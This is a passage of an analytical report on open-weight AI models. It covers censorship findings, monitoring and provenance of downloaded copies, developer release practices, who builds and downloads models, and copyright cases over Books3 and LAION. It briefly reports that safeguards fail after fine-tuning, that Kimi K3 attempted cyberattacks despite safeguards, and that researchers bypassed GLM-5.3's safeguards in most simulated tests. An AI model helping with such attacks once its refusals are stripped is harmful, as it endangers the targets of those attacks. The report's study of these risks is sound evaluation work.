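CAISI also tested whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions by asking questions in several languages and counting how many of the party's talking points each answer matched. DeepSeek V3.1 matched 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the American models matched 2 to 3 percent (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). NIST wrote in its summary that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones, which is accurate but sounds more dramatic than a gap of two or three percentage points in English.

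In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the earlier test. A tester working only in English would have called the model fairly uncensored, which supports the argument that the variety of inspectors matters as much as their number.

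Independent researchers have reported similar faults in Alibaba's Qwen, which people have downloaded more than 3 billion times. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, from October 2026, describes research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Airbnb and Uber are among the American companies that use Qwen. A company may never notice the censorship if it only uses Qwen to sort customer messages, but it should notice if it builds a history tutor on the model.

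Anyone can discover censorship by asking a chatbot about Tiananmen Square, but they need the weights to find out whether it comes from the model or from a separate filter on the company's website. Ticong reports that the censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, where no such filter exists, so at least part of it is in the weights. Downloading the model would be enough to avoid a website filter, but removing censorship from the weights requires retraining the model, as Perplexity did with R1.

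A developer who censors a model on purpose will not regard the censorship as a fault. Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the government's line, so Alibaba could hardly remove the censorship from its Chinese products even if foreign researchers complained. Only outsiders are likely to remove it, and they can do so only because the weights are public.

### Nobody sees how people use downloaded copies

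The same freedom makes it much harder to know what people do with a model. The developer of a closed model can search its records for signs of abuse, identify the account responsible and close it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that, for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse, trace a particular case to its source or know when somebody has removed the safeguards.

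Download counts are a poor substitute for records of use, because a single download might serve a million customers or sit unused on a disk. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 did, but this doesn't show how much less it was used. To work out how often a model causes harm, researchers need both the number of harmful uses and the total number of uses, neither of which can be learned from download counts.

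The House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from three companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor), but concluded that much of this use is hard to track. Somebody can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without saying where it came from. A customer of one of those products would not know that CAISI's findings applied to it.

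Some visibility remains because many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers much as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues describe closed developers' own view of what customers do as narrow, and outsiders usually learn only what those developers choose to report. For some users, such as a hospital that does not want patients' records to leave the building, the lack of monitoring is the main attraction of open models.

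Still, a court or regulator could demand a closed developer's records, whereas nobody holds such records for the copies of GLM-5.2 running on private machines. CAISI can establish that GLM-5.2 will help build an attack, but neither CAISI nor Z.ai can count how many people have asked it to. Publishing the weights therefore makes the model easier to examine but makes it harder to see how people use it. This is probably worthwhile for faults like bias or an inflated score, since testing the model reveals most of what matters. The tradeoff is much worse when the harm depends on who is using the model and why.

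### Tools for tracking modified copies

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. One group concerns provenance and forensics, which involve tracing where a model came from and where its copies are. With good tools, a researcher who found a fault in one model could identify the models derived from it and warn the people running them.

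Tse and colleagues describe several partial methods. Researchers can infer which original model a modified one descends from. This is easiest when they have both sets of weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. If the modified copy is hidden behind an app, they can see only its answers. A developer can prepare for this by training a fingerprint into the model before release, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who later gets that reply from an app has good evidence of which model the app uses. Other researchers propose a searchable atlas showing how the models on public sites are related.

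People who want to hide a model's origin can defeat tracing and watermarks with some effort, and an atlas of public sites leaves out private copies. The methods should work best on companies that have nothing to hide but have lost track of what they were using. That would still be useful, because many of the people who need a repair are in this position. None of the methods shows what people are doing with a copy.

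Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove faulty versions they distribute or attach warnings to them. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control. But when somebody uploads a modified copy of a model, the original restrictions on its use often disappear.

### What a developer of open models now accepts

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework in November 2026. The framework is notable because Z.ai profits from open models and three of its employees helped write it. In it, Tse and colleagues claim the usual benefits for open weights and add that outside testers can attack a model with the same tools criminals would use. They concede that these benefits depend on whether people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

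However, they accept that an open release is irreversible and that current safeguards often fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. Their main conclusion is that developers have to do more before release because they can do so little afterwards. A developer should modify its own model in the ways an attacker might, test the most dangerous version it can produce, and give auditors full access to the weights. It should also set a lower limit on dangerous abilities than for a closed model. If a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the developer can only rely on other people to limit the damage.

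Testers can find some faults in this period before release. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights. The British and American institutes had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They did not need public weights for this, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Four days is also very little time to retrain a model of that size.

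Z.ai allowed more time for its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, while acknowledging that it could not control how people would use or change the model once the weights were out. Selected partners got access first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also said it would restrict the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. They quote an observer who believed no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

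Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice. The delay was a real concession by a company competing to publish first, but it did not produce strong safeguards. A month after the weights came out, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, reported using simple techniques to bypass the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Z.ai can train a more resistant successor, but people who prefer the weaker safeguards can keep using GLM-5.3.

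The framework is guidance, and it leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and causes harm. Tse and colleagues want people who adapt models, companies that host them and businesses that deploy them to set up their own procedures for managing risk. That is sensible because they are the ones who can install a repair, but a developer cannot make them do it.

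## Who takes part in building and adapting open models?

A handful of organisations train large models from scratch. Many more people adapt a published model, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. Z.ai would like the people who adapt its models to manage some of the risks, but adapters are a small minority of those who use open models. Most users only download a model and run it. Evidence of wider participation often consists of download counts, but the organisations that train a model choose its data, its languages and which requests it refuses.

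### How many people build, adapt or download

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models by the end of July 2026, and very few of them were large models trained from scratch. Most American open models with over 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 of Hugging Face's report on the first seven months of the year. The main exceptions came from Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI.

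Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, identified about 100,000 people who had contributed to models on Hugging Face by October 2023. The site had 13 million users in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Even if the number of contributors had grown tenfold by then, they would have made up less than 8 percent of users. Osborne and colleagues also found that 89 percent of contributors had never worked on the same model as anyone else. Someone can fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen alone and without telling Alibaba, whereas programmers on a shared software project have to agree on what goes into it.

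Counts of adapted models differ widely. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen (Fortune, 2026), while Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Labelling may explain part of the gap. In March Hugging Face had counted 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. Some derivatives took months of research and others took a few minutes of automatic conversion, so even the lower count is a poor measure of how many people did substantial work.

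### Who gets the downloads

Nearly all downloads go to a tiny share of models. In 2023, 71 percent of the 348,181 models that Osborne and colleagues examined had no downloads, and 1 percent accounted for 99 percent of downloads. By July 2026 there were over eight times as many models, and 1.5 percent of them accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. Open-source software shows a similar pattern, because most uploads are experiments or copies for the uploader's own use.

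The claim that just 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, which appears in both Hugging Face's account and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, is probably a mistake. Hugging Face gives the exact share as 49.6 percent, but Longpre and colleagues report that same share for a sample of 2,875 models, which they built by taking the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks.

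Longpre and colleagues also tracked what kind of developer the downloads went to:

| Developer | 2022 and earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individuals with no listed affiliation | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Part of the large apparent shift in downloads towards ordinary people is real, but some of it reflects repackaging. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models, including one serving the desktop program LM Studio, had over 22 percent of recent downloads. These groups make models much easier to run but don't decide what goes into them. When the researchers credited each download to the original model's developer, the share going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20 percent to more than half, so repackaging cannot explain the whole change.

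Downloads may already be shifting back toward fewer developers. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each developer's share of downloads and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if one developer has every download and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. This measure fell steeply after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022 and hobbyists began making their own versions, then started rising in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 percent of downloads of models from the previous year.

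Two counts put Chinese models ahead of American ones in downloads, but by very different margins. Longpre and colleagues found that China had 17.1 percent of recent downloads and the United States 15.8 percent. They included every kind of AI model, counted at most one download per user per day, and could not assign a country to well over half of the total. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models, including repeated and automatic downloads. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads, or 56 percent, compared with 35 percent for American ones.

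Lambert and Brand found that 69 percent of new fine-tuned and adapted language models in February 2026 started from Qwen, up from 1 percent two years earlier. Thousands of people are therefore building on one company's decisions, including its decision to censor some political subjects. Most will keep whatever they do not notice or lack the resources to change.

Longpre and colleagues list no African or Latin American country among the leading sources of models. Some of the developers whose country is unknown may live in these regions, but the download data can't show how many.

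### Projects that set out to include people

Several projects have tried to bring more people into building models. They differ most in who made the decisions.

| Project | Who took part | Languages | Who made the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Anyone who joined its online chat server | Mostly English | The most active volunteers, later a non-profit's staff |
| Masakhane | 144 people from 17 African countries by early 2020, and more since | Over 30 African languages in its first large study | Its members |
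| BLOOM | Over 1,000 volunteers from more than 70 countries | 46 | Volunteer working groups, with Hugging Face coordinating |
| Aya | About 3,000 people from 119 countries | 101 | The research arm of the company Cohere |
| Apertus 1.5 | About 130 named people, all at Swiss institutions | Over 1,000 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre |

EleutherAI began in 2020, when volunteers on a chat server set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. They published the Pile, a text dataset, that December and their first GPT-Neo models three months later. Others then built extensively on their work. Osborne and colleagues listed the 100 models most often used together with others in demonstration apps, and EleutherAI had made 15 of them, three more than Meta. The volunteers could not have afforded the computing power themselves, and Google and the cloud company CoreWeave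 provided much of it.

BLOOM's organisers let any three or more volunteers who spoke a language fluently add it to the model if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. The French government's grant of supercomputer time limited how large the model could be and how long the team could train it. Only 18 people edited the model's page on Hugging Face, the most for any model there in 2023, though much of the work took place elsewhere.

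Aya had more contributors than BLOOM, but their role was narrower. They wrote and corrected example questions and answers in their own languages, while Cohere's researchers designed the project and trained the model. Cohere published the first Aya model on permissive terms and later ones under a licence that forbids commercial use.

Apertus covers by far the most languages, mainly because its developers trained it on web text in all of them. Xu and colleagues publish the charter of principles that guides the model's behaviour, so a Yoruba speaker in Lagos can read what the Swiss team decided. This is unusually transparent, but it gives the speaker no part in the decision. Masakhane covers many fewer languages, but its members, including people with no formal training in the field, chose the languages, translated the texts and judged the results.

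### Te reo Māori and the case for restriction

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked the public to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train a speech recognition model.

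Te Hiku restricts who can use the recordings. Its licence treats the broadcaster as their guardian, and outsiders need its permission and must use them in ways that benefit Māori. If Te Hiku had published the recordings freely, a large company could have built a product from them and sold it back to the people who had donated their voices. Because the community kept control, it can refuse such a company or set a price.

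Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents Te Hiku's project as a success for open AI. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes of this project and two others, "They own it, and that is the whole idea". Openness did help, since Te Hiku built its first system with speech software that Mozilla had published. But ownership here means that people can refuse uses of their data, and they give up that ability when they publish the data for any use.

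Restricting access has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot freely check the recordings for errors, and a Māori programmer who disagrees with Te Hiku has fewer alternatives than if the data were public. The restrictions also protect only the data Te Hiku holds. OpenAI trained its open-weight speech model Whisper on about 1,400 hours of audio labelled as te reo Māori, which it had collected from the internet without asking the tribes.

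### Does openness leave power where it was?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known objection to claims that open AI spreads power in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They accept that publication lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that training a competitive one requires huge amounts of computing power, data and paid labour, which a few companies control. Most developers also build with software that those companies created, such as Meta's PyTorch.

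They add that publication can benefit large firms. Outsiders who improve an open model do unpaid work that its developer can use in its own products. Wider use of open models also increases demand for chips and cloud computing. A company that looks generous may also find it easier to argue against regulation.

Recent evidence fits much of this. Nvidia and AMD, which both sell AI chips, each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, far more than anyone else. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face concluded that the two companies had tuned many of these models to their own chips, partly to show off the hardware. Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models, also sells cloud computing.

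The history of open models since 2021 also supports the point about resources. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) named Masakhane and EleutherAI among the grassroots efforts to counter the concentration of AI in large companies. It predicted that a large gap would remain between companies' private models and open ones because training requires so much data and computing power. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the gap is now two to five months on a combined ranking that Hugging Face cites. The gap narrowed because well-funded companies published their models, not because volunteers caught up.

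The objection looks weaker in its claim that openness entrenches the leading firms. In Longpre and colleagues' data, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama was the basis for 44 percent of new adaptations in August 2024 and 11 percent eighteen months later. Users can easily leave an open model, so its developer may not keep its advantage for long. However, most users who switched moved to another large company's models, and chipmakers can profit whichever model people choose.

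### What people have built that nobody sold them

The objection is about who controls the most capable models. A group that needs a translation tool for a neglected language may not care who controls them, as long as it can get a model good enough to adapt.

In 2022, David Adelani and other researchers in the Masakhane network fine-tuned translation and language models that Google and Meta had published, using a few thousand translated sentences in each of 16 African languages. These included Fon and Mossi, which Google Translate did not then support. Fine-tuning large published models worked better than the alternatives the team tried, even for languages the original developers had left out, although translation quality remained low for some. For most of these languages, the team could not have collected enough text to train such models from scratch.

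Mozilla also points to farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture did the early work by retraining a Google image model on a few thousand photographs of cassava leaves from Tanzania. The farmers benefit from using the model, but professional scientists built it. Likewise, Adelani was at a German university in 2022, and some of the translation team worked at large technology companies.

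These examples show that published weights can remove the most expensive step for people with expertise and some local data, but not how many groups lack the other things they need. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, the most common challenge with open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27 percent. The share was similar in North America (26 percent) and in South Asia and South America (28 percent). But a survey of developers would miss people who could not afford to start, and the regional results have no row for Africa.

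### Sharing control of data and computing power

One response to Widder, Whittaker and West is to share the scarce resources as well as the finished models. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning research on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. Ostrom distinguished between a resource open to anyone and a commons, whose members set rules for using it. Long-lasting commons tended to have clear membership, a way for the people affected to change the rules, and monitors accountable to those people.

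By that standard, an open-weight model on Hugging Face is not a commons. Anyone can download it, nobody can monitor its use, and downloaders have no vote on the next version. Te Hiku's recordings come much closer to being one, since the community decides who may use them and can refuse people who break the terms.

Garrido-Merchán describes several ways to share control of data. In a data trust, a trustee has a legal duty to act for the people the data describe. A data cooperative belongs to its members, much like a credit union. Federated learning lets organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data. All of these depend on not making the data public.

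Computing power is easier to govern than data because a supercomputer can't be copied, but it is far more expensive to share. The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC programme offer researchers publicly funded machines. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, recommends a strategy for giving public-interest projects access to computing power for training, adapting and running models. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, notes that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good, the label for open technology that serves development goals.

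Public computing would help a group like Masakhane, and it has already supported large models such as BLOOM and Apertus. However, governments pay for the machines and decide who may apply, so public computing is closer to a public service than to one of Ostrom's commons. Researchers who win time on a EuroHPC machine can train the model they want, but they have no automatic say over who gets the next allocation.

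## Has publication brought new groups into AI governance?

Most people who adapt an open model have no influence over its developer. Supporters of publication also hope to attract newcomers who don't want to build AI but who look through published material, find they have a personal stake in it and demand a change. The child-safety groups that confirmed the abuse images in LAION-5B got involved this way. Novelists and illustrators are the other usual examples.

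Some of these people might have become involved anyway, since ChatGPT, a closed product, also drew schools, trade unions and parliaments into arguments about AI. People who are heard still have no say in decisions unless they have a seat on the body making them or a right that a court will enforce. Payments also have some value, but they give people no control over what a developer does next.

### Authors who found their books in Books3

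In October 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser released Books3, the text of 196,640 pirated books, and EleutherAI included it in the Pile. Presser suspected that OpenAI had trained on a pirated library and wanted other developers to have something comparable. For almost three years anyone could download Books3, but authors had no practical way to check whether their books were in it. The writer and programmer Alex Reisner then built a searchable list by extracting titles and names from long strings of text. He explained the process in a Literary Hub interview, *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*, and presented the search tool in September 2023 in The Atlantic's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*.

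Authors around the world searched the Books3 dataset for their own work. It contained thousands of Australian books, according to the University of Wollongong's *Books 3 has revealed thousands of pirated Australian books* (2023). The novelist Richard Flanagan told the Guardian, "I felt as if my soul had been strip mined".

The first lawsuits and the main takedown came before the tool, so it cannot have prompted them. Two novelists sued OpenAI in June 2023, and in July the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued OpenAI and Meta on the same day. In August the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the main host of Books3 to remove it, although copies remained elsewhere. The group's involvement was unsurprising, since it had been pursuing pirates for years.

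In the two July lawsuits, disclosure gave the writers stronger evidence against Meta than against OpenAI. Against Meta, they could cite the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3. OpenAI had not named its sources, but the writers still sued, submitting ChatGPT's summaries of their books and arguing that it must have trained on the full text. In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on training, despite the better evidence about its data, because the writers had shown too little harm to the market for their books. The judge left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files.

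### From Books3 to a $1.5 billion settlement

The public dataset mattered more in the case against Anthropic. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2024), Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson acknowledged that they could not know exactly what Anthropic had trained on. They argued that it had used their books because it had said that it used the Pile, first in a 2021 research paper and later to reporters, and public reporting showed that their books were in Books3, which was part of the Pile. At the first hearing, Judge William Alsup ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to share the basis for this with Anthropic's lawyers, according to the court record in Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*.

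Anthropic had not published Claude's weights or a list of the books it used for training, so the authors built their case on data that somebody else had published and on the company's own statements about using it.

In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. Anthropic's records showed that one of its co-founders downloaded Books3 in early 2021, followed by about five million files from the pirate library LibGen and two million from another, PiLiMi. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was legal but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025).

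Alsup then had to decide whose claims could go forward together. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) accepted a class of copyright owners with books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, which came with catalogues of titles, authors and standard book numbers. Alsup refused a class for Books3 because its records were too poor to identify the books reliably. The original complaint had named Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* because it was in Books3. The court's list of the plaintiffs' works includes that book only under Books3, so it fell outside the class. Johnson's company stayed in the case because Anthropic had also copied another of his books from LibGen.

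Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. A new judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The administrators had sent notices to almost 595,000 potential class members, and by April owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the 482,460 eligible works. Victoria Strauss's blog post *Anthropic Settlement Update* (Writer Beware, 2026) cites estimates that usually less than 10 percent of people file claims in such settlements. Many authors probably learned of their claim from these notices or from other writers, rather than by searching Books3.

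After fees, the settlement comes to about $3,127 per claimed work. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split this equally. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 books on the list, so it could receive about $21 million. By early September 2026, law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a member of the class had filed a faulty notice of appeal against the settlement itself, which could delay payment.

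The settlement gave authors no control over future training. It covers only what Anthropic did before August 25, 2025, and under Alsup's ruling the company can train on a book without asking the author if it has bought and scanned a copy. People sent the court 54 objections or comments, and the new judge overruled every objection. Others left the settlement to sue separately. In June 2026, a large group including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel sued the company and two of its founders in *Shakespeare v Anthropic*.

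It is unclear whether this case would have happened without Books3. OpenAI had faced a growing number of lawsuits for more than a year before authors first sued Anthropic (O'Brien, 2024, *Anthropic accused of seeking to profit…*). Authors would therefore probably have sued Anthropic eventually, but with weaker evidence and perhaps too late to get a settlement of this size. Publishing Books3 also caused part of the injury by giving Anthropic nearly 200,000 pirated books in a convenient package.

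In a later case, authors learned of a developer's source because a court had made the company produce documents. Those documents, from the lawsuit against Meta, showed that it had used LibGen, and The Atlantic then released a tool for searching LibGen's catalogue of about 7.5 million books, according to the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch.

### Artists who searched the LAION index

Artists faced a similar problem with LAION-5B. People cannot see which pictures are in the index without following its links (Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*). In September 2022 the start-up Spawning launched Have I Been Trained, a website that let anyone search the index by keyword or picture (The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*).

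Artists could also use the site to ask developers to leave their work out of training data. Stability AI said it would consider these requests when training Stable Diffusion 3, and Spawning had collected about 80 million by the deadline in March 2023 (The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*). That was a little over 1 percent of LAION-5B. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people using the search tool had opted out about 40,000 works, or one in 2,000. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock.

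The numbers suggest that organisations already in control of large collections did most of the opting out. But individual artists may have encouraged ArtStation to act by filling the platform with protest images against AI in December 2022.

The opt-outs did not affect earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which people had already downloaded. Artists had used a public dataset to win this concession, but Stability AI later published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 without its training data, so artists and other outsiders could not check whether the company had kept its promise.

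The search results were also useful in court. Three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. In October 2023 the judge dismissed most of their claims, partly because two of the artists had not registered their copyrights. But the judge let the cartoonist Sarah Andersen's main claim against Stability AI continue, accepting that her results from Have I Been Trained made it plausible that the company had used her work. In August 2024 the judge let the artists' revised copyright claims proceed against Midjourney too, although its models are closed.

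### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It said people might use the full model to produce convincing false news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes research with outside partners and provides a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models.

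The main newcomers were people who could build such a model themselves. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full version by August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in an AI newsletter. Connor Leahy, then a student, made one of these copies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that he planned to publish it but decided not to, to help establish responsible release habits. AI21 Labs released a smaller model, arguing that it was no larger than those already public.

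OpenAI's decision to withhold the model probably drew far more attention than full publication would have. The case is better evidence that a visible refusal to publish can start a debate about governance than that publication brings in new groups. Most participants in the debate already worked on AI or followed it closely. MIT Technology Review reported a mixed reception and quoted Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, calling the staged release "a useful experiment".

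The debate produced no binding rule. OpenAI later offered GPT-3 through an API without publishing its weights. Leahy helped found EleutherAI the next year and later became a prominent campaigner for strict limits on advanced AI. He is an example of an outsider entering governance, but he got there through technical skill and persistence, and nobody had given outsiders a role in OpenAI's decisions.

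### DeepSeek R1 and governments

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app at the end of January, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices in February.

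These measures were mainly a response to the app and service, which sent users' data to China. Companies that downloaded R1 and ran it on their own computers avoided this problem. Italy's regulator did not need published weights to become involved, since it had already temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy in March 2023. Much of the shock in financial markets came from DeepSeek's statement that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million. A closed developer could have published the same figure, though investors might have been less willing to believe it if outsiders could not test the model.

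Publication had a clearer effect on the argument over open models. After a Chinese company gave away a model nearly as good as the best American ones, American supporters of open models could present openness as a matter of national competition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Supporters were still making the argument in an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), in which they called for a strong American open ecosystem that gives Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

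DeepSeek's release changed what governments wanted from open models more than it changed who took part in AI governance. Presidents, regulators and large technology companies already had influence. The release did help academics be heard, such as Lambert, who started a campaign that summer for more American open models.

### What ChatGPT did without publication

Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, New York City's schools had banned it, the US Senate had questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and members of the European Parliament were adding rules for general-purpose models to the proposed AI Act. To get involved, these people needed only to see what the product could do or that their students were using it.

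Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, writes that even the wider debate about open and closed models began after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers had been arguing about publication since GPT-2, but few other people had noticed.

ChatGPT's launch can't explain all of the new groups' involvement, because artists began searching LAION-5B two months earlier. By then they had seen Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and two closed models, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Wide use of image generators probably made artists angry whether or not the models were open, and the public index then let them find their own pictures.

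Hollywood screenwriters got further without either kind of publication. They went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that September. Under the contract, studios cannot require writers to use AI, or reduce their pay or credit by treating AI-generated text as source material. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and meet with the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use AI. The writers won these terms because the studios needed their work, and they did not have to prove what was in anyone's training data.

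### Who answered when the US government asked about open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, asked for comments on open weights in February 2024. If open models had brought many new groups into governance, some should have appeared in the responses. NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, classified 326 of them:

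| Who commented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Universities, think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Others | 4 | 1% |
| Governments | 0 | 0% |

Aaronson found that most of the individuals who gave their names had a direct stake, for instance as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers, and that very few commented as consumers. The high share of individuals therefore does not establish broad public participation. Aaronson and Moreno call the respondents insiders, which seems too strong for teachers and artists. The whole group is also hard to classify because 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the consultation reached far beyond people who were already interested.

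NTIA did little to attract anyone else. It published an official notice with 52 detailed questions, most of which people left unanswered, and its head spoke about the consultation at Washington think tanks. Australia received 510 submissions to a broader consultation on responsible AI in 2023, about twenty times as many per person as NTIA did. It gave people longer to respond and held public meetings, and a scandal over automated welfare debts was in the news at the time. The US Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments when it asked about AI and copyright in 2023. Many writers and artists already believed that AI companies had taken their work, whereas far fewer people could see how a rule on model weights would affect them. Writers and artists also had organisations to tell them about the consultation.

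The people who commented also differed from the wider public. Most supported open-source AI, though with some concern about its risks. Aaronson cites a 2023 poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours tighter regulation, published the poll, and the word "powerful" may have made respondents more cautious. But a government that relied only on the comments could easily have overestimated public support for open models.

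In July 2024 an NTIA report recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. Aaronson criticises the report for giving no details of the public's comments. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had commented, praised it as informed by a diverse range of people from industry, universities and civil society. The recommendation fits what most commenters wanted, but without an explanation from NTIA nobody can tell whether the comments influenced it.

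### Who gained a seat, a right or a payment

| Group | Seat in decisions | Right | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the Anthropic settlement | None | None over future training | About $3,127 per claimed book, often split with the publisher |
| Artists who opted out of Stable Diffusion 3 | None | A voluntary promise they could not check | None |
| Outsiders who reproduced GPT-2 | None | None | None |
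| People who commented to NTIA | None | None beyond the chance to comment | None |
| Hollywood screenwriters, who did not rely on publication | Meetings with studios on request | Contractual limits on the use of AI | Protection of existing pay |

Publication gave authors and artists evidence, which ChatGPT had not provided, that their own work was in a particular dataset. A novelist who finds their book in Books3 can show a judge a possible injury, rather than only a worry that AI companies have copied books. They must still show that a developer used the dataset. Anthropic's admission that it used the Pile, which includes Books3, established that link, but the link is much harder to establish when a company never names its sources.

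Even then, the value of the evidence depends on rights people already have. One author commented on Writer Beware that Anthropic had downloaded two of their books, but that the publisher had registered the copyright for only one. The author can claim a share of the settlement only for the registered book.

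## How much does open release add to misuse?

People who want to harm others can use published models as freely as authors and artists used published data to protect their own interests. The main objection to publishing weights is that the developer cannot then recall the copies, stop users from removing a model's refusals, or suspend somebody who uses a copy to commit a crime.

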